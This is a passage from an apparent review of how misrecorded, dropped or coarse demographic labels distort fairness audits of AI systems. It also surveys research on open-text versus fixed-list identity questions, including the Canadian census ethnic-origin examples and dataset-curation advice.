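Splitting a category many ways also makes it likely that some subgroup will look worse by chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran simulated audits on US census survey data. When a fix narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results for combinations of race and sex got worse in 69.9% of cases. But the same test also showed worse results 55.0% of the time when it compared two unmodified models that differed only in their random starting point.

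### Misplacement

Now suppose that two groups have true error rates *e_A* and *e_B*, and that some people are in the wrong one. Let *a* be the share of people recorded as A who really belong to B, and *b* the share of people recorded as B who really belong to A. If misplaced people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group, the audit finds

recorded rate for A = (1 − a)e_A + a·e_B

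recorded rate for B = b·e_A + (1 − b)e_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

recorded gap = (1 − a − b)(e_A − e_B)

Suppose groups A and B have true error rates of 10% and 2%, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of people recorded as A and B who belong to the other group. If both shares are 0.2, the audit reports error rates of 8.4% for A and 3.6% for B, so a true gap of 8 points becomes 4.8. The recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. It is zero when *a* + *b* = 1, and when the sum is greater than 1, the better-served group looks worse served. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves this relation for two common fairness measures and notes that the labels hold no information about the groups when *a* + *b* = 1.

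The share of a recorded group that actually belongs to another group can be far larger than the share of labels that are wrong. In a hypothetical population of 9,900 people from group A and 100 from group B, 1% of each group is mislabeled as the other. Ninety-nine A people are recorded as B and one B person as A, so the recorded B group has 198 members, half of whom belong to A. The measured gap between the groups is roughly half the true gap, even though 99% of the labels are correct.

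Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied regression, which estimates the difference between groups after allowing for other factors. They showed that when there are more than two groups and auditors use race guessed from names and addresses, the estimate for each recorded group is a weighted average of the true effects for everyone in it. This tends to pull the estimates towards the majority group's, even when most of the guesses are right.

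Mixing groups can also create a false gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has an error rate of 3% for White and Hispanic people and 7% for Black people. If a fifth of the people recorded as Hispanic are Black, the measured rate for the Hispanic group is 3.8%, which is 0.8 percentage points higher than the rate for White people.

### When mistakes are related to the outcome

The formula fails if the system treats misclassified people differently from the rest of their true group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) give an invented example in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse, so the lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who cannot see which group anyone belongs to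 assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. The auditor then finds approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

Thirty per cent of the people in each recorded group are misclassified, so the formula would predict a measured gap of 0.4 × 40, or 16 points. That prediction is far off because the auditor moved exactly the members of each group whose outcomes differed from the rest. In a second example, the lender slightly favours group B over group A within each neighbourhood, and the measured gap is 46 points when the true gap is 10.

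Labeling mistakes can also reverse a gap when they are more common among people for whom the system fails. In an invented example, a face-matching system fails for 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 20 of 1,000 in group B. Annotators mislabel 200 people from A as B. Unusual or badly lit faces confuse both the annotators and the system, so 70 of A's 100 failures are among those 200 people. The recorded A group now has 30 failures among 800 people, or 3.75%, and the recorded B group has 90 among 1,200, or 7.5%. An audit using these labels would find that the system works worse for B, although the true failure rates are 10% for A and 2% for B.

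Chen and colleagues took about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' race, and guessed race again from neighbourhood alone. Giving each applicant a single guessed race overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. This was mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants were labelled correctly only if they lived where their own group predominated, and those applicants got loans less often than Black and Hispanic applicants living elsewhere. Counting each applicant fractionally across races, as some regulators' analysts do with BISG, understated the gaps.

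Other studies also disagree about whether guessed race exaggerates or shrinks gaps. Xin and colleagues cite two analyses of mortgage data in which BISG exaggerated gaps, and one of small-business lending, by Greenwald and colleagues, in which BISG shrank them. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a replacement for BISG, puts the distortion in the small-business study at up to 43%. In their own test, Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by zip code, and found that guessed race could make a gap either smaller or larger. Someone who has only guessed labels therefore cannot correct the result by scaling it up.

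Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that in general no method can recover the exact gap between groups when membership is inferred from names and addresses. For example, a neighbourhood might have 50 residents from group A and 50 from group B. If an auditor knows only this and that a lender approved 60 of the residents, the lender may have approved everyone in A and 10 people in B, or the reverse. The gap could be anything from 80 points in A's favour to 80 points in B's. Kallus and colleagues compute the full range of gaps consistent with the data and recommend reporting that range. It narrows when names and addresses are better predictors of group membership, and if all of it lies on one side of zero, the auditor can be confident that a gap exists.

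*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how one large platform uses probabilities of race to estimate gaps among its US members. The platform estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. In a separate survey, where members stated their own race, the figures were 34.6% and 33.4%. The two methods agree on the order of the groups and roughly on the size of the gap, but the survey offers only limited confirmation because its respondents were clearly unlike the membership as a whole.

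### Dropping

Auditors often exclude people whose group is missing or unclear, much as FairFace discarded faces on which annotators could not agree. Suppose a group has 1,000 members and the auditor excludes 50 as unclear. The system has a 30% error rate on those 50 and 3% on the other 950. The reported error rate is 3%, but the rate for the whole group is (15 + 28.5) ÷ 1,000, or 4.35%.

The audit understates the group's error rate by the share of people discarded multiplied by the difference between their error rate and that of the rest of the group. Here that is 0.05 × 27, or 1.35 percentage points. The effect on the gap between groups depends on whom the auditor discards from the other group. If the other group has a 4% error rate and loses nobody, the first group's reported rate is 3%, one point lower, when its actual rate is 4.35%, 0.35 points higher.

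Assigning race by a probability threshold can discard many people. When Chen and colleagues assigned a race only if its probability exceeded 50%, they left 6.5% of mortgage applicants unclassified. Raising the threshold to 90% left 63% unclassified and overstated the gap even more.

A group can also almost vanish from a dataset even though nobody has deleted a record. According to *STRATA*, BISG gets the race of about 85% of Florida voters right but misclassifies 99% of the people whose race is "Other", placing nearly all of them in larger groups.

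When a study records a small group separately, it can find an error gap as large as the better-known ones. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial speech recognisers on speakers from the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people. On average, the programs got 21% of words wrong for Yakama speakers, 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian speakers. The gap between Yakama and Caucasian speakers ranged from two percentage points for IBM's program to ten for Apple's. A comparison of only African American and Caucasian speakers would have missed the Yakama gap.

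Grouping people under "Other" still counts a model's errors on them, but the resulting error rate doesn't describe any actual group. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues of 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Four models that predicted readmission passed a fairness test comparing Black and White patients. They failed only for "Other", which held less than 6% of patients. Some of those patients may have been there because their label was wrong or missing.

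### Training on the wrong labels

Developers also use group labels to correct unfair models. They may add a fairness constraint to training, such as requiring the model to identify about the same share of qualified applicants in every group. If the labels are wrong, training enforces the constraint only for the groups as recorded.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, used 48,842 census records to test how wrong race labels affect a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With correct labels, a model trained under a fairness constraint met that constraint on new data, and its error rate was 14.6%, against 14.5% for a model with no constraint. The researchers then changed the race labels of 10% to 50% of people at random. The constrained model still met the constraint for the recorded groups but violated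 it for the true groups, and the violation grew with the share of wrong labels.

The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, so the developer would have had no warning. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) explains that, in general, errors in group labels mainly affect a model's fairness, while errors in the outcomes it learns to predict mainly affect its accuracy.

One remedy is to use the misplacement formula to set a stricter limit on the recorded gap. If a developer will accept a true gap of 5 points, and *a* and *b* add up to 0.4, the recorded gap must be no more than 3 points. Lamy and colleagues propose this, using estimates of *a* and *b*. Wang and colleagues instead train the model to satisfy the fairness rule for every set of true groups compatible with the estimated labelling errors. The two versions of their method met the rule on average at every level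 of noise, but made more errors overall. Both remedies need a good estimate of how often the labels are wrong, which usually means finding out some people's true group.

Flawed group labels can still be better than none. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern studied a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions separately for each group to equalise error rates, in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019). They proved that the method never increases the gap in error rates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and correct answer, mislabelling must be unrelated to the model's prediction, and the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to no more than 1. If either condition fails, even moderately, the adjustment can widen the gap. The proof also assumes that labels are correct when the adjusted model is in use, so it does not cover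 a lender that never learns its applicants' race.

Wrong labels may do more damage in training than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a training method that uses group labels to narrow the gap in how often a model gives a positive answer. Its test on celebrity photographs varied the quality of those labels:

| Group labels in training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Not used | 52.8 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 |
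| 30% missing | 28.0 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 |

With 30% of labels wrong, the method was no better than ordinary training. On this evidence, a developer who doubts a label should leave it blank instead of guessing, at least for training. But the test removed labels at random, and people who leave a question blank may differ from those who answer.

Some methods use no group labels and concentrate on the examples the model gets wrong. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while adding errors to the recorded sex. One label-free method was among the four that did consistently well, though the best method varied by dataset. The researchers still needed correct labels to find out which methods had worked.

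Training on finer labels does not guarantee a fairer model. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people labeled as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. The experiment always measured the gap between the finest groups, and training on the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. A developer might therefore reasonably train on broad groups, but would still need the finer labels to check for gaps between the finer groups.

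### When misfit is too rare to matter

If 1% of the people recorded in each of two large groups actually belong to the other group, and these recording mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, an 8-point gap shrinks to 7.84 points. Sampling error would hide a change that small in most audits. Likewise, if the auditor in the dropping example had discarded five people instead of 50, the reported 3% would be only about 0.14 points too low.

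Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion that holds even when labelling mistakes are not random. If each recorded group is the right size, and at most 1% of each true group has the wrong label, then a model that meets its constraint on the recorded groups can miss it on the true ones by at most one percentage point. This guarantee would not apply to the invented population of 10,000, where mislabelling was just as rare but nearly doubled the recorded size of the smaller group. The possible distortion depends on how many people are mislabelled relative to the size of the smallest group being compared.

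An audit's choice of fix for a model may be less sensitive to missing training labels than it seems. When Tomar hid some or all of the group labels during training, the choice changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% of comparisons between two runs with complete labels that differed in their random settings and sampled records. Tomar kept complete labels for measuring the gaps between groups, so the result does not show that an audit can measure those gaps without labels.

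When a category misfits only a few people, an audit can compare groups accurately and still miss a serious failure. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people recorded as female are non-binary, and that a system has an error rate of 30% for them and 3% for the other 990 (the numbers are again invented). The recorded error rate for women is 3.27%, which is close enough to 3% for a comparison with men. But the audit has no separate error rate for the non-binary people, for whom the system is ten times as likely to fail.

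## What do people write when asked to describe themselves?

An open field would let those ten people record that they are non-binary, if they chose to. Whether it would help an auditor also depends on what everyone else writes in it. Several teams of survey researchers have given the same people both an open question and a fixed list and compared the answers. None was building a fairness dataset, but a dataset maker who wanted an open field would have to ask much the same questions.

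### Short answers

*Race as an Open Field* (Croll and Gerteis, 2019) used a nationally representative panel of Americans who had chosen their race and ethnicity from a fixed list when they joined and later described themselves without a list. Most still wrote the standard labels. The main exceptions were people who had earlier identified as Hispanic or mixed-race, whose answers were more complicated and more likely to change. Some time had passed between the two questions, so some of these changes may reflect a real change of mind rather than the change in format.

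People in the same standard category may use different words for it. Some of Croll and Gerteis's respondents wrote "White" and others "Caucasian", some "Black" and others "African American", and in some cases the choice, which a checkbox would not record, was associated with important social differences. A small group refused to identify with any race, which a fixed list can record only as a blank or as "Other".

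*In Their Own Words* (Fritch, Arbeit and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot survey of US university and college faculty in which 465 people ticked at least one race or ethnicity and 408 of them also wrote something about it. About half of the 465 added information or commentary, and the other half wrote nothing or repeated the box they had ticked. Of those who added something, 43% named a country other than the United States and another 30% named a foreign region.

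A lot of what respondents added would be of little use in an audit. One person was a "British Isles mutt", another a "Midwestern white guy", and a third wrote only "burns quickly in sunlight". Some cited DNA tests. One respondent of Scotch-Irish descent explained that the connection was too many generations back to mean much, and settled for "white". But a few answers gave information that no box on the form could record. A Venezuelan respondent was unsure of their race and suggested "mixed?". Another wrote "I present and am received as white", which describes perceived identity, although the question asked only how they identified themselves.

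More than 80% of these faculty members were White, and the smaller groups had only a handful of members each, so the survey is weak evidence about any one minority. Still, the checkboxes may have fit American Indian or Alaska Native and Middle Eastern or North African respondents worst. Eight of the ten in the first group and six of the eight in the second ticked more than one box, compared with about 6% of White respondents.

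*Contesting Racial Categories* (2025) reports on a much larger set of open answers, from 24,000 US college students. The answers included national and ethnic identities, broad labels that cover several peoples, mixed backgrounds, unknown origins, and refusals to be categorised. The paper acknowledges that survey methodologists usually advise against open race questions because the answers are ambiguous, but argues that the students' answers prove that the listed categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. This is compatible with Croll and Gerteis's result, since a list can fit most people and still leave some out.

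Answers about gender match the list even more closely. Pao and Pai (2024), in *Alignment Between Open- and Closed-ended Responses for Gender and Sexuality*, surveyed about 2,600 people in the United States and Britain through an opt-in online panel, and found that 99% of the written answers on gender agreed with the person's choice from a list. This figure is high mainly because nearly everyone is a man or a woman and says so. Only 28 people wrote something that fitted neither word, and their answers were a mixture:

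| What they wrote | People |
|---|---|
| A transgender, non-binary or other gender term | 11 |
| "Unsure", "Prefer not to say" and similar | 3 |
| Invalid answers, such as "43", "Straight" or "bcde" | 14 |

So half of the 28 unusual answers were useless. If an analyst put all 28 into a group for "another gender", fewer than half of its members would have named another gender, and any error rate for the group would have the mixing problem described earlier.

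Only 80% of the written answers about sexuality matched the list, and agreement was lower among people who were not straight. Some of the mismatches were identities missing from the list. Others came from people who misread the question and gave their gender or marital status (one wrote "MANAGOMOUS"), described their sexual behavior, or named the gender they were attracted to instead of a label for themselves. A coder could reasonably treat other answers, such as "straight until I have a little liquor", as a joke or as information. A mismatch therefore doesn't always mean that the open question collected useful information the list would have missed. Pao and Pai conclude that open gender questions are probably feasible in large surveys, while open sexuality questions may suit small samples whose researchers can tolerate some confusion.

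The studies above gave each person both formats. Garbarski, Dykema and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Measurement of Gender in Surveys*, instead randomly assigned more than 13,000 students at a large Midwestern university to report their gender either by choosing from a list or by writing in an empty box. After the researchers sorted the written answers, the two groups had similar shares of each gender, and gender was related to the students' other answers in similar ways. The box led to more skipped questions and took longer to fill in. The random assignment makes this the best evidence that a one-line open field produces about the same overall gender counts as a decent list.

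### Asking for whole sentences

While testing wordings for the survey in *In your own words*, Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) found that people described their race, gender and sexual orientation in only a word or two unless asked for a minimum length. The final question on race was "how would you describe your race and/or ethnicity?", and it asked for at least two to three sentences. Italic text below the question suggested topics such as customs and traditions, languages in the family, and ways race had affected the person's life. The questions on gender and sexual orientation followed the same pattern, but suggested milestones instead of customs.

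They asked 1,004 US adults these questions between September 2024 and January 2025 on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They deliberately recruited far more people from minorities than a random sample would contain. About 400 participants came from a subsample that was only 15% White, about 300 from one split evenly across five sexual orientations, and another 300 from one weighted towards transgender and non-binary people. About 15% of the final sample gave a gender other than man or woman, while fewer than 0.5% of Pao and Pai's respondents wrote such a term.

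The answers were fairly short, with a median of 31 words on race, 26 on gender and 24 on sexual orientation, though one person wrote 352. After writing, participants answered detailed fixed-choice questions on the same three subjects. The race question had eight options and allowed more than one choice, the gender question had two parts (current gender, then whether the person was transgender), and the sexual orientation question had 12 options.

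The researchers then asked participants whether their written text included important details that the multiple-choice answers had missed. For race, 67% said yes, compared with 61% for gender and 63% for sexual orientation. Minorities were more likely to say yes. The odds of a yes (the number who said yes divided by the number who said no) were 2.0 times as high for people who were not White as for White people, 2.6 times as high for people who were not straight as for straight people, and 5.0 times as high for everyone else as for cisgender (non-transgender) men and women. Combined with the overall 61% for gender, the last ratio implies that roughly 54% of cisgender men and women said yes, and roughly 85% of everyone else. Gender minorities also wrote 72% more and sexual minorities 66% more, but racial minorities wrote only 15% more than White participants, and Black participants wrote slightly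 less.

These percentages are probably somewhat high, because participants had just made the effort to write three short texts and few would want to call them unimportant. The suggestions also invited them to write about food, family and language, which checkboxes about race were never meant to record. Even so, about a third of participants said their text had added nothing important.

### From sentences to themes

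Comparing a thousand short essays usually means having trained readers sort them by hand, which is slow, so Wang and colleagues built a four-step method that finds recurring themes automatically. They ran it separately for race, gender and sexual orientation.

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embedding of "My parents came from Hanoi" would be close to that of "My family is Vietnamese" and far from that of "I never think about gender". The researchers used an OpenAI model that produces 3,072 numbers per answer. No single number has a meaning a person could name, because each mixes many ideas.

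The next step is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. This one had to rebuild all 3,072 numbers from only 32, of which at most four could be nonzero for any one answer. Because of this limit, the network does best when each of the 32 stands for a pattern that recurs across many answers. One of them might respond whenever somebody writes about immigrating.

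The network did not label its patterns, so in the third step a language model named them. For each pattern, the researchers showed GPT-4o the ten answers that scored highest on it and ten random answers that scored zero, and asked what the first ten had in common that the others lacked. For example, answers about home-cooked meals handed down in the family and about regularly eating Chinese dishes yielded the theme "mentions cultural food as important to identity". Of three candidate names for each pattern, the researchers kept the one that best distinguished high-scoring answers from zero-scoring ones. They then removed names that did so poorly and themes that described only writing style, such as very short answers. This left 26 themes for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation.

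Finally, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read every answer and marked whether each theme applied. Each answer on race became a row of 26 yes-or-no values that ordinary statistical software can handle. One participant described being Mexican American, growing up around Spanish speakers without learning the language, eating a mixture of Mexican and American food, and having a Southern way of speaking. That answer got a yes for five themes: ancestral origin, being Mexican American, family languages, Spanish as part of family or culture, and food. The scheme doesn't require anyone to fit a single group, so it avoids the forced choice that Common Voice gives a trans woman.

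To check the yes-or-no labels, a trained researcher labelled 100 answers for each of 24 themes without seeing the model's decisions. The median agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65 overall, 0.77 for race, 0.67 for sexual orientation and 0.54 for gender. The researchers tried two models with two prompts each, and all four combinations scored between 0.54 and 0.56 on gender, so the low agreement seems to come from the gender themes rather than the choice of model. Those themes may be vaguer, and two human readers might also disagree on them, but this can't be checked with only one human labeller.

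The method also misses subjects, some of which matter for fairness. When Wang and colleagues read 100 answers on race by hand, they found that 5% mentioned discrimination, 5% privilege, 6% skin colour or other physical features, and 8% religion, none of which had become a theme. The network has only 32 patterns available, so it mostly captures common subjects. Allowing 64 brought back several of the missing ones, including discrimination, but also produced many near-duplicates. The filter for badly named themes also removed speaking Arabic and celebrating Lunar New Year, two markers of smaller groups. Anyone using this method to avoid erasure would need to check what the settings leave out.

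### What the ticked boxes could not predict

Wang and colleagues measured how much the themes overlapped with the boxes people had ticked, since themes that only repeated the boxes would add no information. They used R², which here is the share of the variation in whether a theme appears that the boxes account for. It would be 1 if the boxes always predicted whether a person's text contained a theme, and 0 if they did not help predict it at all. The median theme had an R² of 0.15 for race, 0.12 for gender and 0.22 for sexual orientation.

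The boxes predicted themes that are themselves labels much better, scoring 0.77 for "mentions being Black or African American" and 0.78 for "self-describes as lesbian." They were nearly useless for predicting who would mention being born in the United States (0.01), food as part of their identity (0.04), or a feeling of not fully belonging to their race (0.05).

A low R² can arise in two different ways. The theme of being Vietnamese had an R² of only 0.09, although nearly everyone who mentioned it was Asian. If 150 of 1,000 people tick "Asian", and 15 of them and nobody else write that they are Vietnamese, the R² is about 0.09 because 135 of the 150 Asian people don't mention the theme. In this case the text identifies a smaller group within a broad category, much as the Boston hospital's finer codes identified Brazilian patients among White ones, and an auditor could compute an error rate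 for that group if it had enough members.

Some people mention food when they describe themselves and others don't, but the list was never meant to measure that. A low R² here shows that people have more to say about being Mexican or Polish than the name of the group, not that anyone ticked the wrong box. The medians combine features like this with ones the list is meant to measure, so they can't be read as the share of people whom a fixed list misdescribes.

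Some themes would make good questions for a future list. Wang and colleagues take the many answers about fluidity, and about still working out one's gender or orientation, as support for offering "Questioning" as an option and for asking people again over time. They also note that some themes matched questions researchers already consider important, such as whether a person is a first-generation immigrant, although the prompt didn't mention immigration.

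### Does the extra information predict anything?

The researchers tested whether the themes helped explain six things participants had reported about themselves, including health, income and how often they faced discrimination in daily life. For each, they built one statistical model with only the ticked categories and another that added the themes, then compared how much of the variation between people each model explained, adjusting for the number of variables. Asterisks in the table mark statistically significant gains.

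| Outcome | Race | Gender | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 4% → 6%* | 7% → 10%* | 9% → 11%* |
| Physical health | 2% → 5%* | 5% → 8%* | 8% → 9% |
| Life satisfaction | 1% → 3% | 6% → 10%* | 8% → 9% |
| Importance of this identity to the person | 30% → 33%* | 5% → 9%* | 4% → 11%* |
| Income | 2% → 4% | 4% → 5% | 5% → 6% |
| Everyday discrimination | 2% → 2% | 3% → 3% | 4% → 5% |

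These gains are real but small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues present them mostly as ratios, such as a 1.9-fold improvement for race and physical health, which is a rise from about 2% to about 5% of the variation explained. Even with the text, more than 90% of the variation in health remains unexplained. The gains are largest for how much the identity matters to the person, which is also the question closest to what people had just been writing about.

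The bottom row is the most relevant to a fairness audit, since audits are about how people get treated. In that row, the themes added nothing significant for any of the three identities. One possible reason is that the 32 patterns did not cover the few answers that mentioned discrimination. Another is that strangers treat people according to what they see, which people may not mention when describing themselves. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

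The researchers also looked at which themes went with which outcomes. People who wrote about not fully belonging to their racial group reported worse mental and physical health than others who had ticked the same boxes. People who wrote about a fluid or uncertain gender reported lower life satisfaction. These links fit earlier research on belonging and health, but the researchers call them exploratory. That caution is justified because they tested each theme separately, 242 combinations of theme and outcome by the counts they give, without correcting the individual estimates for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about 12 of these would look significant by chance alone. The data also can't show whether a sense of not belonging harms health, poor health makes people feel cut off, or something else causes both.

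### What people think others see

For each identity, Wang and colleagues also asked an open question about how participants' own descriptions compared with how they believed others perceived them. A multiple-choice version followed, with answers from "Mostly the same" to "Completely different", plus "Unsure". The researchers counted every answer except "Mostly the same" as a reported difference, which came to 64% of answers for race, 52% for sexual orientation and 39% for gender. These figures include people who were unsure or who said the two were "somewhat the same". The sample also included many people whom strangers often misread, so the figures are not estimates for the general public.

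In their written answers, participants thought others judged their race and gender from their skin colour, body shape, voice and facial hair, and their race also from their name. Some Asian participants wrote that others took them for Chinese, and some White participants wrote that others saw them as generically white, with no interest in where their families came from. Participants thought others judged their sexual orientation from their partners, which an annotator who has only a photograph can't do. A bisexual woman married to a man, for example, would be assumed to be straight.

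This question captures what Hanna and colleagues, borrowing Roth's term, call reflected race, which an auditor might use as a stand-in for observed race. Asking people how others perceive them is easier than asking the others, and the answer may be quite accurate for someone who hears the same wrong guess every week. But nobody in this study compared the participants' beliefs with how other people saw them.

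### How the question steers the answer

People in this study wrote a lot about language and ancestry, and the prompt had suggested language. Wang and colleagues accept that their suggestions may have shaped the answers, but note that people also raised themes the prompt never mentioned, such as fluidity and discomfort with labels. The Canadian census gives clearer evidence of how much suggestions can change open answers, because it accidentally created something close to an experiment.

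The Canadian census asks for the ethnic or cultural origins of a person's ancestors and lets people write in up to six. Until recently, the form also listed example answers. Smith and McLeish (2019), in *Technical report on changes in response related to the census ethnic origin question*, explain how Statistics Canada chose the 28 examples on the 2016 form. Nineteen were the most frequent single answers from the previous round, five represented Indigenous peoples, and four covered parts of the world that were otherwise missing. "Jewish" had been on the 2011 form, but other answers, including "Iranian", had since overtaken it, so Statistics Canada dropped it under this rule.

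The number of people reporting Jewish origins fell 54%, from 309,650 in 2011 to 143,665 in 2016. Deaths and emigration could not account for the fall, and Smith and McLeish found no processing errors, so they linked the two rounds person by person. Of the people who had reported Jewish origins in 2011, 70.7% did not do so in 2016. About three-quarters of these people reported a new origin, most often Russian, Polish or Canadian, and two-thirds had given their religion as Jewish in 2011. The most likely explanation is that people took the question to be about countries, since nearly all the remaining examples given with it were nationalities. Reports of Israeli origin also rose sharply.

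Part of the drop would have happened anyway, as the count had been falling slowly since the 1990s. Smith and McLeish estimate that between 270,000 and 298,000 people would have reported Jewish origins if the example had stayed, so the missing word probably accounts for most of the decline. Adding an example can also raise a count. About 1 million people reported "Canadian" as an origin in 1991, and 8.8 million did in 1996, after the word joined the list of examples, though a media campaign in 1991 had already urged people to write it. The count for "Iranian" barely changed when the word was added in 2016, perhaps because someone from an Iranian family can infer from "Chinese" and "Polish" what sort of answer is expected.

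The linked records also show that people's open answers change even when the form stays the same. Of the people who reported English origins in 2011, 35.2% left them out in 2016, and nearly as many others added them. The total hardly changed, so the published counts alone would not reveal these changes. But a dataset that used the answers to assign individuals to groups would have put many people in a different group five years later.

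For the 2021 census, Statistics Canada replaced the printed examples with a link to a long list of origins. According to the *Jewish Independent* (2023), a Canadian newspaper, 282,015 people reported Jewish origins that year, which is within the range that Smith and McLeish had estimated for 2016. However, Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025) reports that some people in tests could not find their origin in the linked list, and others did not know how many generations back to go. For 2026 the agency put the list in alphabetical order and added a definition of "ancestors". Smith and McLeish expect that if the form gave no examples at all, people would answer at whatever level of detail occurred to them, and someone with Somali ancestors might write only "African".

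A dataset maker who offers an open field still chooses categories to some extent, through the examples, the instructions and the length of the box. These choices are harder to see in the finished data than a list of checkboxes is.

### Who gains from an open field

An auditor would put most people in the same group whether they filled in an open field or chose from a list. Men and women who are not transgender mostly write "man", "woman", "male" or "female", and most White and Black Americans write the same word a checkbox would offer. When asked for full sentences, they may add detail, but it seldom changes which group's error rate they count toward.

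Open fields mostly help people whom a fixed list describes badly. Mixed-race and Hispanic people can give answers that don't reduce to one box, non-binary people can use their own word, and members of a small group inside a broad category, such as Vietnamese people among Asians, can be identified in the data. Participants told Wang and colleagues something similar, and gender minorities were the most in favor of describing themselves in their own text. It is less clear how much of this gain depends on the open format, because a longer list that allowed several choices would capture some of it. Wang and colleagues' two-part gender question identified transgender and non-binary participants without any free text.

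An open gender question can identify trans men and women less well than a well-designed list, because many of them answer "man" or "woman", which is true but doesn't show that they are trans. The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a long-running national survey, has used an open gender question since its sixth wave. *Gender Differences in the Longitudinal Relationship Between Psychological Distress and Perceived Social Support* (2026), which uses the survey's data, reports that very few participants explicitly said they were a trans man or trans woman, and that the trans people who did not say so can't be distinguished from other participants. Identifying them would require a separate question about being transgender or about sex recorded at birth.

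The same paper shows that answering an open question in their own words does not guarantee that people will be included in the analysis. Transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse people made up 1.1% of the sample, and the researchers left them out when comparing women with men because the group was so small.

Small numbers are the main obstacle to measuring gaps between groups with an open field. Pao and Pai found 11 people who used a transgender, non-binary or other gender term among about 2,600. At that rate, a survey would need some 47,000 respondents to find 200 such people. Even with a group of 200, the bank audit's six-point gap had a margin of error of about four points. Wang and colleagues got enough gender-diverse participants to study by recruiting them specifically, using a Prolific filter based on the platform's own fixed list of genders.

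## What do proponents of open fields recommend, and which AI datasets have tried them?

The most detailed advice on open fields in AI datasets concerns photographs of people. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), written for people who collect images to test computer vision systems, recommends that the people pictured label themselves from a fixed list with a write-in option, rather than in a blank box. All the authors worked at Sony AI, a research laboratory that later built a dataset on these principles.

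They developed the advice by discussing principles from medical research ethics and reviewing earlier datasets, including some that their makers had withdrawn. They did not test one form against another, so their claims about how people answer rely on earlier survey research.

### The advice and the reasons for it

Andrews and colleagues want people in photographs to supply their own labels. Strangers who guess someone's race or gender bring in their own biases, and a wrong guess can cause psychological harm. An organisation may also have to disclose its guesses, because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people ask what data it holds about them.

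Andrews and colleagues say that open questions give more accurate answers than fixed lists, but tire respondents, need a lot of coding and are harder to analyse. As a compromise, they recommend a write-in field alongside the fixed options. It lets people describe themselves, and their answers show dataset makers which options to add next time. They advise against labelling the field "other", because the word marks the people who use it as outsiders.

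The claim about accuracy is too broad, since the gender surveys by Garbarski and colleagues and by Pao and Pai found little difference between the formats for most people. The write-in is meant for the minority whom a list describes badly.

Andrews and colleagues would also let people choose as many categories as they like and answer separately for each image. A woman who submits one photograph from before her transition and one from after could then give different pronouns for each. Because a photograph shows a single moment, its label does not go out of date when the person changes, but Andrews and colleagues would still let people update it.

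Proponents suggest asking for pronouns instead of gender. People increasingly state their pronouns on social media, at work and in schools, and recording them makes misgendering less likely. Proponents also recommend always letting participants decline to answer.

In place of race, Andrews and colleagues suggest asking about ancestry, for example "Where do your ancestors (e.g., great-grandparents) come from?" Participants would choose from the regions in a standard United Nations list. They cite research that found ancestry a more stable and less confusing concept than race or ethnicity. In the Canadian census, however, many people's reported origins changed from one round to the next, which gives some reason to doubt that ancestry is stable. UN regions are broader than the census origins, so someone who switches from English to Scottish would stay in Northern Europe, though someone who switches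 from English to Canadian would still move to another continent.

Proponents of open fields also recommend recording physical features such as skin colour, eye colour and hair type, which they think can serve as objective measures of diversity. For disability and pregnancy, they would rely on voluntary answers and publish only totals.

### The costs they accept

Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions about identity can burden people whose identity is fluid. They also note that people from underrepresented groups may be reluctant to take part, and mention African Americans' historical mistrust of clinical research. They argue that staying out of a dataset doesn't protect anyone from a system that misjudges them.

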